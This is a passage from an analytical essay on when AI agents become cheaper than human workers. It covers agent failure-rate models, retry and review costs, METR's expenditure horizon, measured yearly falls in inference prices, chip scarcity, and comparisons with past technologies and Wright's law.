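human-cost ratio = r × 2^(t/h)

and the ratio reaches 1 when

t = h × log₂(1/r)

Suppose an agent's half-life is two hours, a little less than METR's estimate for GPT-5, and each attempt at a task costs a thirtieth of what a person would be paid to do it. On two-hour tasks the agent needs two attempts on average and costs 7% as much as a person. On eight-hour tasks it needs 16 attempts on average and costs 53% as much. The costs are equal at 2 × log₂(30), or about 9.8 hours. On a 16-hour task the agent costs 8.5 times as much as a person, and on a 40-hour task about 35,000 times as much.

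In this model, making each attempt ten times cheaper would move parity only from 9.8 hours to 16.5, while doubling the half-life would move it to 19.6.

The assumption of a constant failure rate has not held up well. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a formula that lets the failure rate change during a task, and found that for every model he tested, the rate fell as the task went on. Ord accepted the correction in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The new formula replaces t/h with (t/h)^k, where k is 1 if the failure rate is constant and less than 1 if it falls. Ord puts k at around 0.6 for most models and 0.37 for people, whose success rates decline more slowly on long tasks.

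With k at 0.6, the agent in the example reaches parity at about 28 hours instead of 9.8. The cost of checking lowers this figure, because someone has to check every failed attempt as well as the successful one. The table shows the task length at which the agent reaches parity for three checking costs. The highest, 24% of the person's pay for the task, is what expert review cost on OpenAI's GDPval tasks.

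| How the failure rate changes during a task | Free checking | Checking costs 10% of the person's pay | Checking costs 24% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 9.8 hours | 5.8 hours | 3.8 hours |
| Falls as for most AI agents (k = 0.6) | 28 hours | 12 hours | 5.7 hours |
| Falls as for people (k = 0.37) | 147 hours | 36 hours | 11 hours |

When checking is expensive, the shape of the failure curve matters much less. The numbers for long tasks are also uncertain, because Hamilton's and METR's formulas fit the data about equally well but differ widely for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon, where there are few results.

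Splitting long tasks into parts can reduce the cost of failure. If its failure rate is constant, an agent with a two-hour half-life would need 256 attempts on average to complete a 16-hour task in one go. If the buyer splits the task into eight two-hour parts and checks each before starting the next, each part takes two attempts on average, and the human-cost ratio falls from 8.5 to 0.07, or to 0.54 if each check costs 24% of a person's pay for that part. Without the checks, splitting saves nothing, because the chance that all eight parts are right is still 1 in 256. If the failure rate falls during a task, splitting without checks lowers the chance of success, because each of the eight fresh agents would start with the high failure rate of a new task. A single agent working straight through would succeed about 1 time in 11.

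METR chooses tasks that can't easily be split into independent pieces, and gives the example of debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

Retries are wasted on tasks the agent can never do. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third, each attempt at a two-hour task costs $8, and an engineer would charge $240. If the agent had a 50% chance of success on every task, retrying until it succeeded would cost $16 on average. With METR's split, retrying would never succeed on a third of the tasks. A buyer who hires the engineer after four failures would spend an average of about $18 per task on the agent and $85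 on the engineer, or $103 in total. This is much more than $16 but less than half the price of using the engineer for everything, provided the buyer can recognise failures at little cost.

But a failed attempt may still be useful. The formula counts an eight-hour job that is nine-tenths finished as worthless, although a person might finish it in an hour. Continuing one attempt can also work better than starting over. *Infrathon* (2026), a test in which agents make AI software run faster, compared one long run with the best of two or four shorter runs that used the same total chip time. GPT-6 Astra did better with the long run on all six tasks, while Claude did better with the shorter runs on three of the six. For models like Astra, a buyer probably needs to spend less than the cost of independent retries.

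Finally, half-lives are growing. Rein told Filan that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and about every four months since 2024. If each attempt still costs a thirtieth of a person's pay, the task length at which the agent costs as much as a person doubles just as often. Three doublings, or one year at the faster rate, would raise it from 9.8 hours to 78, even if the failure rate is constant throughout a task. This assumes that longer horizons don't come from spending a larger share of the human cost on each attempt, and Ord and Greenblatt disagree about whether that is true.

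### What agents cost in 2026

Individual agent runs still cost little compared with professional wages. *AgentTime* (2026), an October study of whether agents can work for a requested length of time, tested three recent agents on the same 666 runs at maximum reasoning effort. At list prices, the runs cost about $3,000 with OpenAI's Sol ($4.50 each), $9,000 with Claude Fable 5.1 ($13.50 each) and $12,000 with Astra ($18 each). An engineer paid $120 an hour earns $18 in nine minutes.

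*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports higher costs on long AI research and development tasks run in June and July. Claude Opus 4.7 had the best results and cost $89.90 per attempt on average, while GPT-5.5 cost $16.50 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro $4.30. The scores come from the best of three attempts, so a buyer who wanted Opus 4.7's score would pay about $270, or two and a quarter hours of the engineer's time. GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 to Opus 4.7's 0.790 for less than a fifth of the price, so the last small improvement was expensive, as Ord's saturation points would suggest.

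Agents also cost less than people across a wider range of occupations. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) found that people charged $24.79 per task on average, while agents running on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 cost $0.94 and $2.39, or about 4% and 10% as much, before counting failures and checking. None of these studies can show whether agents' costs are rising as a share of human costs, because they don't compare successive models on tasks with known human costs.

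METR (2026) came closer in July, when it proposed measuring an agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent is better value only below that budget. METR tried the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Contestants had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. From interviews with two leading contestants, METR estimated that each further 1% improvement takes a person about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

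METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000, for tokens and for renting chips to run experiments, to improve a record from March 2026. Two models from August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR reran their programs, and both had expenditure horizons of zero. GPT-5.5 made a real gain of about 1% and had an expenditure horizon of $2,300. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and had a horizon of $3,300.

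The newer models did better without a higher limit, since all six had the same maximum budget. This is the kind of progress Greenblatt described, and it widened the range of budgets in which an agent beats a person from nothing to a few thousand dollars. At the top of the budget, though, agents still cost more than people. A person would charge about $3,750 for a 1.5% gain, so Opus 4.8's human-cost ratio was about 2.7 if it spent the full $10,000. The contest's maintainer would have accepted only about 60% of its speed-up, which raises the ratio to 4.4. For GPT-5.5, the same calculation gives 4, or 8 if only the half of its gain that he would have accepted is counted.

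METR explains the pattern by comparing research to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples it can reach, and a better agent can reach higher. Running the same agent again finds few improvements that the first run missed, whereas people keep finding improvements at a steady rate. If agents improved until their returns fell no faster than people's, they could stay cheaper at any budget, and METR's measure would no longer apply.

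Part of the agents' expense came from METR's setup, which gave them constant access to 32 chips that they probably used wastefully. As a result, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR doubts that a more efficient setup would change the expenditure horizons much, since the gains level off anyway, but such a setup would lower the ratios above. If experiments were 80% of Opus 4.8's $10,000, its tokens cost only $2,000, about half of what a person would charge for the whole gain.

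The estimate of human cost matters more. If a 1% improvement cost a person $1,000 instead of $2,500, the expenditure horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall from $3,300 to $120, and if it cost $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. METR's estimate may well be too low, because it leaves out much of the time contestants spent thinking and the work of researchers whose ideas they borrowed. It also covers only one narrow problem. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had not tested the newest models of that summer, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps on average for similar results, which would make it cheaper if each step cost the same.

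## How long a new capability stays unaffordable

Epoch AI's main answer to Ord is that an expensive start would not last, because the cost of a capability falls quickly once someone has demonstrated it. What matters is the fixed-capability cost, the lowest cost at a given date of reaching a set level of performance. If it falls by the same factor every year and wages stay the same, the earlier formula for the delay that a cost limit causes also gives the affordability gap. With the limit set at parity, it becomes

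affordability gap in years = ln(R) / ln(f)

where R is again the starting human-cost ratio and f the yearly fall in cost. A system that starts at 100 times a person's cost reaches parity in two years if costs fall tenfold a year. Starting ten times higher adds only one more year. A slower fall does more damage, since at twofold a year the same system would need 6.6 years.

With 1,024 attempts per puzzle, OpenAI's o3 cost $4,560 for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, or 912 times the $5 fee for a person. By the formula, the cost would take 3.0 years to match that fee if it fell tenfold a year, and 4.2 years if it fell fivefold. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat o3's score 14 months later for about 50 cents a puzzle. To drop below $5 in that time, the cost had to fall about 340-fold a year.

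Much of that speed comes from the wasteful starting point. With six attempts at each puzzle, o3 cost $26 a puzzle, for which the formula gives a gap of 0.7 to 1.0 years. Within eleven months, a model with about the same score cost less than $5 a puzzle. The formula therefore worked fairly well when R came from a reasonably efficient run. First demonstrations are often inefficient, because a company that wants a record can spend as much as it likes.

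Relying on this one test would still be a mistake, because developers had targeted it. Its puzzles are also short and have definite answers, unlike most office work, and costs have fallen at very different speeds on other tests.

### Measurements of the yearly fall

In 2025, Epoch AI measured how fast the price of reaching particular scores on six benchmarks had fallen. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Across all the benchmarks and scores, the rate ranged from ninefold to 900-fold a year. The fastest drops were all recent, and Epoch was unsure whether they would continue.

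These were prices per token, so they did not reflect changes in the number of tokens a model needs. In its February 2026 reply to Ord, Epoch AI said the older figures were not ideal evidence for this reason and because they were probably unusually vulnerable to distortion by models that had trained on the tests.

The reply used the cost of a whole test instead. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens and the older o4-mini needed 43 million, but each GPT-5.2 token cost about three times as much. The total cost therefore fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch put the general trend "very roughly" at five- to tenfold a year.

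Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT reached a similar range with more data in *The Price of Progress* (2025). They multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged at the time, then estimated how the cost of achieving the same score changed between April 2024 and November 2025. Their main results cover only models that scored higher or cost less than anything before them, since a buyer who cares about cost would ignore the rest.

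| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME (contest mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 | 1.6-fold |

Software repair is the closest of the three to paid work, but it has the weakest evidence. The estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that costs did not fall.

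Epoch AI's most recent estimate, published in September 2026, is that the cost of completing tasks has fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. The estimate covers different models, reasoning settings and token budgets.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall, using the methods that statistical agencies apply to computer prices. Zhu, at the Oxford Internet Institute, combined 21,024 list prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from many benchmarks, and used a regression to measure the change in price per token at constant capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price fell about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, with an interval from 10% to 59%. The prices of existing models fell only 7% a year, because sellers rarely cut them. The savings came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

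Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, which is closer to the figure needed to estimate the affordability gap, but could not establish a decline. Every interval for the change in price included zero, so the price may have risen or fallen. Zhu acknowledges that this is weak evidence against Epoch's 13-fold figure. Zhu had to apply token counts from a single mid-2026 measurement to all earlier months, and the data covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's list of the most cost-effective.

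The gap between 1.7-fold and 13-fold arises partly because Zhu averages over the whole market. A buyer needs only one affordable system, so the price of the cheapest model at a given capability level is more relevant than the average. Even so, Zhu found that the lowest price per token fell only 1.6-fold a year among models above the median capability of January 2025, and 2.3-fold among those above the 75th percentile.

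Newer capabilities seem to get cheaper faster. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their GPQA-Diamond scores, costs fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest-scoring. Human-level AI would be a new capability when it appeared, so this pattern suggests it would not stay unaffordable for long.

The table shows what the different rates imply for four of the starting points from earlier sections.

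| Starting point | Human-cost ratio | Gap at 1.7-fold a year | At 5-fold | At 10-fold | At 13-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 6 attempts | 5.2 | 3.2 years | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, per completed game | 19 | 5.8 years | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Ord's inference-only human-level AI, by the 0.7 rule | 43 | 7.4 years | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| o3 on ARC-AGI-1, 1,024 attempts | 912 | 13.4 years | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |

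The second row is a testable forecast. Astra completed nearly all of the games in September 2026, so AI should match the cost of a human player by about the end of 2027 if costs fall tenfold a year, and by mid-2028 if they fall fivefold.

The formula works less well where a person has to check the AI's output, because checking does not get cheaper along with inference. On OpenAI's GDPval tasks, a professional's work was worth $361 and a review cost $86. If a model succeeds half the time, an attempt must cost no more than $94.50 to match the professional's cost, compared with $180.50 if checking were free. Getting from $180.50 to $94.50 takes about three months if inference costs fall tenfold a year, and about five months if they fall fivefold. But if the model succeeds less than 24% of the time, reviewing its attempts costs more than the professional work they replace, so AI would remain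 more expensive even if inference were free. Buyers would have to wait for a better model or a cheaper way to check.

### New records keep getting more expensive

While a fixed level of performance was getting cheaper, the best available performance was getting more expensive. In a March 2026 revision of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues reported that the cost of running the record-holding model on these three benchmarks had risen 3- to 18-fold a year. The two trends are compatible. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but the next gain in score takes 100 times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

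The questions in a benchmark stay the same, so Greenblatt's point that larger tasks naturally use more computing cannot explain this rise. A person would charge the same to answer them each year, so the human-cost ratio at the frontier was rising, though from a very low level. GPT-5 spent about 76 cents on a GDPval task worth $361. If the cost of frontier work rose threefold a year from there, it would reach the professional's price in 5.6 years. If it rose 18-fold a year, it would do so in 2.1 years. Frontier systems would then start to cost more than people between late 2027 and early 2031, leaving aside review and failures. These dates are rough, because GDPval was not one of the three benchmarks.

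If the trend did continue past that point, each new capability would take longer than the last to become affordable. Suppose the cost of setting a record rises threefold a year and the cost of a fixed capability falls tenfold. A capability that arrives a year later then costs three times as much at first, so it takes about half a year longer to become affordable. If the cost of setting a record instead rose tenfold a year and the cost of a fixed capability fell only fivefold, each year of progress would add 1.4 years to that time.

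Ord's argument also depends on how much of the recent progress came from higher spending. On GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that scores improved only about half as fast once they held cost constant. On mathematics and software benchmarks, record performance improved only 12% to 14% faster than cost-adjusted performance. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning improved these skills without directly raising the cost of using them. That conflicts with Ord's finding that reinforcement learning helps mainly by making longer reasoning useful. Neither side has much data, and Gundlach and colleagues had only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

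### Where the savings come from

Gundlach and colleagues divide the fall in price into the effects of competition, cheaper chips and better methods. To estimate the effect of competition, they looked separately at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. For chips, they used an earlier estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls about 30% a year. They attribute the rest, a roughly threefold fall in price each year, to better methods.

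Their figures for GPQA-Diamond imply annual price reductions of roughly 1.2-fold from competition, 1.4-fold from chips and 3.2-fold from methods, or 5.3-fold combined. For AIME, the factors are about 2.5, 1.4 and 3.3. Competition can lower prices only until they reach cost, so the other two factors are a better guide to the long run. Together they give a reduction of about 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, the costlier o3 run would take 4.5 years to reach parity.

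Better methods let smaller models match larger ones, often through distillation. Developers also build models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has a trillion parameters but activates only 32 billion at a time.

According to Libnanews' *Costs of AI*, a million input tokens and 200,000 output tokens cost $16 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 20 cents with OpenAI's small GPT-6 Luna, at list prices on 10 November 2026. If a model as cheap as Luna could one day do Fable's work with the same number of tokens, the cost would fall 80-fold. There is some precedent for cheaper models catching up. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025), the best open models that can run on a consumer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures.

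Models can also learn to reach an answer in fewer tokens, as on FrontierMath. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

Providers save more through the software that serves the model. Before a model can write a token, the chips must read its parameters from memory, which takes as long for one user as for hundreds. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6 for users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000. Under idealised assumptions, the rack's output keeps rising until about 870 users share it, because each read of the parameters serves all of them. Beyond that point, the chips' arithmetic speed limits output.

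Providers use the chips' arithmetic units to process the next users' documents when the units would otherwise be waiting for memory. Another technique, speculative decoding, has a small model guess the next several tokens and the large model check all the guesses in one pass. Epoch estimates that this makes the rack write about three times as fast but raises its total output only by a factor of 1.6 to 2, because it doesn't speed up the reading stage. A provider gets the gain from each such technique only once, so costs keep falling at the same speed only if engineers keep finding new ones.

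### Reasons the fall could slow

The gap formula assumes that the cost falls at a constant rate. If the fall slows down, the cost may never reach parity with a person's. Suppose the cost falls tenfold in the first year, and each later year brings half as many orders of magnitude as the year before. The total fall then never exceeds 100-fold, so a capability that started at 912 times a person's cost stays unaffordable. If each year instead brings 70% as many orders of magnitude as the last, the same capability reaches parity after about six years, compared with three if the cost kept falling tenfold a year.

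Epoch AI gives several reasons to expect some slowing. Below a certain number of parameters, a model is probably too small to act as a capable general agent, however good its training. Heavily distilled models also seem to be more brittle. Both limits matter more for human-level AI than for a single test, because a small model can more easily store what it needs for contest mathematics than what it needs for most intellectual work.

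Some of the measured fall may also come from training models for the tests. Distilled models tend to do especially well on benchmarks, so a small model may match a large one's score without being as useful.

Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could check showed a pattern consistent with test questions having leaked into training data. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of the models or the rise in their average capability. But under one standard correction for measurement error, removing them roughly halved the estimated increase in price with capability. This made the newer models' gains worth less in money, so the estimated fall in price shrank from 2.1-fold a year to 1.4-fold.

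Epoch AI found similar evidence in November 2026, when it tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even the two models that lead its index of benchmark results. If a model can get a high benchmark score and still not be able to do the job, the falling cost of that score is little help in predicting when AI will do the job for less than a person's pay.

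In an earlier analysis based on prices from mid-2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues thought that the price decline across all models was already slowing toward the lower rate for open models. They attributed much of the larger price drops to competition and other non-technical factors. They also found that input token prices were falling almost twice as fast as output token prices. Systems that reason at length write many output tokens, so they would gain less than the fall in the average price suggests.

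### Scarce chips and prices in 2026

A chip shortage can also keep prices high even when costs fall. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips, which provide about 40% of the world's AI computing power, could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second running Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request contained. It estimated demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. Supply was growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand roughly tenfold, so Epoch expected a shortage soon, especially for agents that keep a lot of text in memory.

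Epoch predicted that the shortage would raise the price of large models. Companies would reserve them for their most productive uses, such as programming, and everyday users would move to smaller models. Small models were improving fast enough to match the current frontier quickly, so Epoch did not expect those users to lose capability. The demand figures were very uncertain because Epoch could not tell how large the models processing the tokens were.

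Chips became more expensive to rent in 2026 but tokens became cheaper, Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, published by Axios on 30 November. Phillips attributes the cheaper tokens to open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. The Ukrainian UA.News article *Витрати на ШІ-токени зросли лише на 1,5% у серпні-вересні*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI halved its prices for two GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, in September, and that Anthropic also cut its prices substantially.

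US businesses paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens at the peak in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a fall of 41%, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported by Fortune (2026). Part of the fall came from businesses switching to cheaper models, which is some evidence that those models can do the work. Frontier models' share of use dropped from 53% in early August to 45% in September. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that the companies using AI most were also slowing their spending fastest.

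Zhu's index fell steeply in 2025 but did not fall at all from January to July 2026, when it ends. Half of its total decline came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. A new capability may therefore stay expensive for many months and then become affordable almost at once, when someone releases a cheaper model. In China, the average price of AI services nearly doubled between the second half of 2025 and 2026, according to a government-affiliated institute cited in Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom*. That average does not hold capability constant, so some of the rise may be due to better models.

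The price cuts of late 2026 don't reliably show that inference got cheaper. Anthropic's customers paid nearly seven times what it cost to serve them in the first half of the year, so the company could lower prices without any technical progress. Meanwhile, higher chip rents raise the cost of each token for any provider renting at current prices. Memory, the scarce part, now makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

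If a shortage let the owner of the first human-level AI charge the same markup, its customers would reach cost parity with human workers about ten months after the owner if costs fell tenfold a year, and about 14 months after if they fell fivefold. During that time, the owner could save money by using the system in place of its own staff, while outside buyers would still find people cheaper.

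## Other technologies that were first demonstrated at very high cost

The measured falls in AI costs cover only a few years and come mostly from benchmarks, but older technologies have a longer record. A reference class is a group of past cases similar to the one a forecaster wants to predict. The forecaster first looks at how often an outcome occurred in the group and how long it took, then considers what is special about the new case. One reference class for human-level AI is technologies that were very expensive when they first worked. Their history can show whether such prices usually fall, how fast, and what stops them from falling, but not how expensive the first human-level AI will be.

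### Which ones became cheap

| Technology | Early cost | Later cost | Time between | Average yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | $95 million (2001) | $525 (2022) | 21 years | 1.8-fold |
| Solar panels, per watt | $1,865 (1956) | $0.38 (2019) | 63 years | 1.14-fold |
| Chess at the level of IBM's Deep Blue | A supercomputer with 480 special chips (1997) | A laptop (about 2001) | 4 years | No dollar figures |
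| Cultured meat | $325,000 for one burger (2013) | Probably still above €10 a kilogram (2026) | 13 years so far | Uncertain |
| Gold made from bismuth | Over $1 quadrillion an ounce (1980) | Still far above the price of mined gold | 46 years so far | None to speak of |

The genome figures come from NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, which tracks costs at the laboratories it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* republishes the series, and DataHub's *The evolution of DNA sequencing costs* gives the last value as $525. The cost fell unevenly, with a sharp drop from about $3 million in January 2008 to about $750,000 that October, as laboratories moved to machines that read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel.

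Part of the cost of the first human genome was the cost of doing it first. NHGRI estimates that it cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second would have cost about $50 million in 2003, a 10- to 20-fold drop using methods that already existed. The first genome had fewer than one error in 100,000 bases (the "letters" of DNA), whereas laboratories now mostly make rougher drafts and compare them with it. The cheap version therefore depends on the expensive one, just as a distilled AI model depends on the original model. NHGRI's figures also leave out quality control and later analysis.

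Estimates of the first solar prices differ. The World Economic Forum's *Explained* (2020) gives $1,865 a watt for 1956, in 2019 dollars. The U.S. Department of Energy put panels at about $1,500 a watt in 1955, but in 1955 dollars, which were worth several times more than 2019 dollars. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* gives the 2019 price.

How long solar power stayed unaffordable depended on what it had to replace. Bell Laboratories showed the first practical cell in 1954, and satellites were using solar cells by 1958, four years later. According to Invention & Technology's *Solar Power*, the batteries on one early satellite died after 19 days, and the solar cells took over. The Department of Energy dates the first cost-competitive navigation lights on offshore oil rigs to 1972, 18 years after the Bell cell. Grid power took more than half a century. TaiyangNews' *IRENA* reports that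 by 2024, 91% of new utility-scale capacity tracked by the International Renewable Energy Agency produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant.

Progress was much faster in chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could evaluate 200 million positions a second and ranked 259th among the world's supercomputers, according to Wikipedia's *Deep Blue (chess computer)*. Two years later, its chip designer wrote in *IBM's Deep Blue chess grandmaster chips* (Hsu, 1999) that a single redesigned chip searching 30 million positions a second might beat the champion from a desktop computer or even a laptop. Better software made the special chip unnecessary. In a book excerpt published by Chess Tigers, a top player recalls preparing for a match planned for 2001 by going through the Deep Blue games on his laptop with Fritz, an ordinary chess program. He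 was shocked to find that Fritz played better. This suggests that a laptop could match Deep Blue within about four years, though it is one expert's judgment and the two machines never played each other.

The first burger made from cultured meat, which is grown from animal cells, cost $325,000, according to Faunalytics' *Can Cultured Meat Displace Conventional Meat?*. For a burger of about 140 grams, that is about $2.3 million a kilogram. The consultancy Arthur D. Little estimates that cultured meat would roughly match the price of ordinary meat at €10 a kilogram, and one of its partners calls that price "scheduled" in FoodNavigator's *Will cultivated meat soon compete on price?* (2026). Producers have not shown that they can sell at that price. The lowest published figure, €7 a kilogram, comes from the same consultancy's 2025 model of a future factory for the French company Gourmey, and The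 Grocer calls it theoretical. Gourmey, now named Parima, has since made a tonne-scale batch of duck at a cost it considers viable, according to Green Queen's *Parima Validates Cost-Effective Commercial Cultivated Meat Production with Vow Partnership*.

If producers reach €10 a kilogram in 2027, the cost will have fallen about 200,000-fold in 14 years, or 2.4-fold a year. That is faster than the average decline in the cost of genome sequencing, but the meat would still cost more than three times as much as chicken, which sold for €2.92 a kilogram in the EU in February 2026.

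Gold made in particle accelerators is the extreme case. Physicists made radioactive gold this way as early as 1937, according to Discover. Scientific American recounts that in 1980 a team in California made gold from bismuth by running an accelerator for about a day at $5,000 an hour, and that one of its members, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, said an ounce made this way would cost more than a quadrillion dollars. Mined gold cost about $500 an ounce, according to Youssef's *Modern Alchemists*, so accelerator gold was at least two trillion times as expensive. If its cost had fallen tenfold a year, accelerator gold would have reached parity in 1992 under the formula for the affordability gap, which gives a date even for things that will never be cheap.

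### Wright's law

In 1936 the aerospace engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the labour needed to build an aircraft fell by the same fraction each time the total number built doubled. *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026) writes the rule as

Y = aX^b and learning rate = 1 − 2^b

where Y is the average cost of a unit, a the cost of the first one, X the number made so far, and b a negative number. The learning rate is the share of the cost that disappears with each doubling. At a learning rate of 20%, b is about −0.32. If the first unit costs $1,000, the second costs $800, the fourth $640 and the thousandth about $108.

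Solar panels are the standard example. Our World in Data reports that the world had installed 0.3 megawatts by 1976, when a watt cost $106, and 578,553 megawatts by 2019, when a watt cost $0.38. Installed capacity doubled 20.9 times and the price fell 281-fold, so each doubling cut the price by about 24%. Our World in Data gives 20%, an average from earlier studies. Its own calculation from these two dates gives 19.3%, but only because of an error in the last step. At 20% per doubling, the 2019 price would have been about $1 a watt.

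The law may also explain why some inventions stay expensive. Manufacturers built only 20 Concordes, and with a 20% learning rate, the twentieth would still have cost 38% as much as the first. The supersonic airliner carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and no airline has flown passengers faster than sound since. Astronauts landed on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972, which is fewer than three doublings, and nobody has walked there since.

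Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law and five other forecasting rules on 62 technologies, including transistors and beer. For each past date, they fitted each rule to the earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law forecast best. Moore's law, in the general form that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, was a close second. The two are hard to tell apart because output usually grows by a steady percentage too, so cumulative output doubles at regular intervals.

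Their forecast for solar power on homes, made from data up to 2009, was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the 2030 range is 27 times the bottom, even though solar power has a long and regular history, much longer than that of AI inference.

Later tests found largely the same pattern. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that costs tended to fall exponentially across 53 technologies, at rates that depended on the technology. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than Moore's. The newest test matters more for AI because it separates the cost of equipment from the cost of installing it. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue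 declining?*, show that solar panels and their installation have both become about 12% cheaper each year. Wind turbines have become 4% cheaper each year, but the cost of installing them has not fallen in almost three decades. They attribute this to turbines growing larger and therefore harder to install, whereas solar panels have stayed about the same size. As a result, they expect wind power to approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour, while solar power keeps getting cheaper.

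The cost of expert review sets a similar floor on the cost of AI work. As with wind, fitting one curve to the total cost of a task would hide this floor.

*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) describes an engineer who uses Wright's curve to plan the next large language model, "with tokens in place of aircraft". The same idea gives a rough learning rate for inference, meaning the percentage by which cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output. Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens grows about tenfold a year, or 3.3 doublings. If cumulative output grows that fast, a fivefold yearly fall in cost, the low end of Epoch's range, implies a learning rate of 38%, and a tenfold fall implies 50%. Zhu's estimate of a 1.7-fold fall implies 15%, which is lower than the rate for solar panels.

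A chip shortage would then slow the fall in cost as well as the growth in output. If output could grow only 3.4-fold a year, Epoch's figure for the growth in supply, a 38% learning rate would cut costs only 2.4-fold a year. A system that started at 43 times a person's cost would then take 4.4 years to reach parity, compared with 2.3 years if costs fell fivefold a year.

That calculation assumes that production itself lowers costs, and the evidence for this is mixed. Our World in Data describes a study of American weapons in the Second World War, when orders rose sharply because of military need, not lower prices. Prices fell faster during the war than after it. But Baumgärtner and Farmer say the same study found that a simple exponential trend predicted prices about as well as production did. For AI, a good part of the saving comes from research into better methods, which can proceed before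 sales grow.

### Where AI inference fits

Four conditions seem to separate the technologies that became cheap from the others, and AI inference meets most of them.

Makers of solar panels, sequencing machines and chess programs can produce many copies of the same product. Cultured-meat companies are trying to do the same. Arthur D. Little advises them to copy a proven production line at many sites, since vessels above 10,000 litres often concentrate contamination risk. AI is easy to replicate because a developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing and run it on chips that factories already make in the millions.

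The second condition is that the technology is far from its physical limits. A particle accelerator can turn only a tiny number of atoms into gold, however well engineers run it. Human-level thinking has no such barrier, because a brain does it on about 20 watts. Chips may never match that efficiency, but they may not need to. Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power implies that one AI worker would need about 3.3 H100 chips. At roughly a kilowatt each and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, they would use about 67 cents of electricity an hour. Heavy inference scaling could still make the worker expensive to run, since 1,000 times as much computing would cost $670 an hour in electricity alone.

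Predicted cost limits can also be wrong. In 2021 the engineer David Humbird argued that the liquid used to grow cultured meat could not realistically cost less than $1 a litre, which would keep the meat above $16 a kilogram, according to Protein Report's *The Case for Cultured Meat Has Changed*. Five years later, Arthur D. Little put the liquid's price close to €0.20 a litre.

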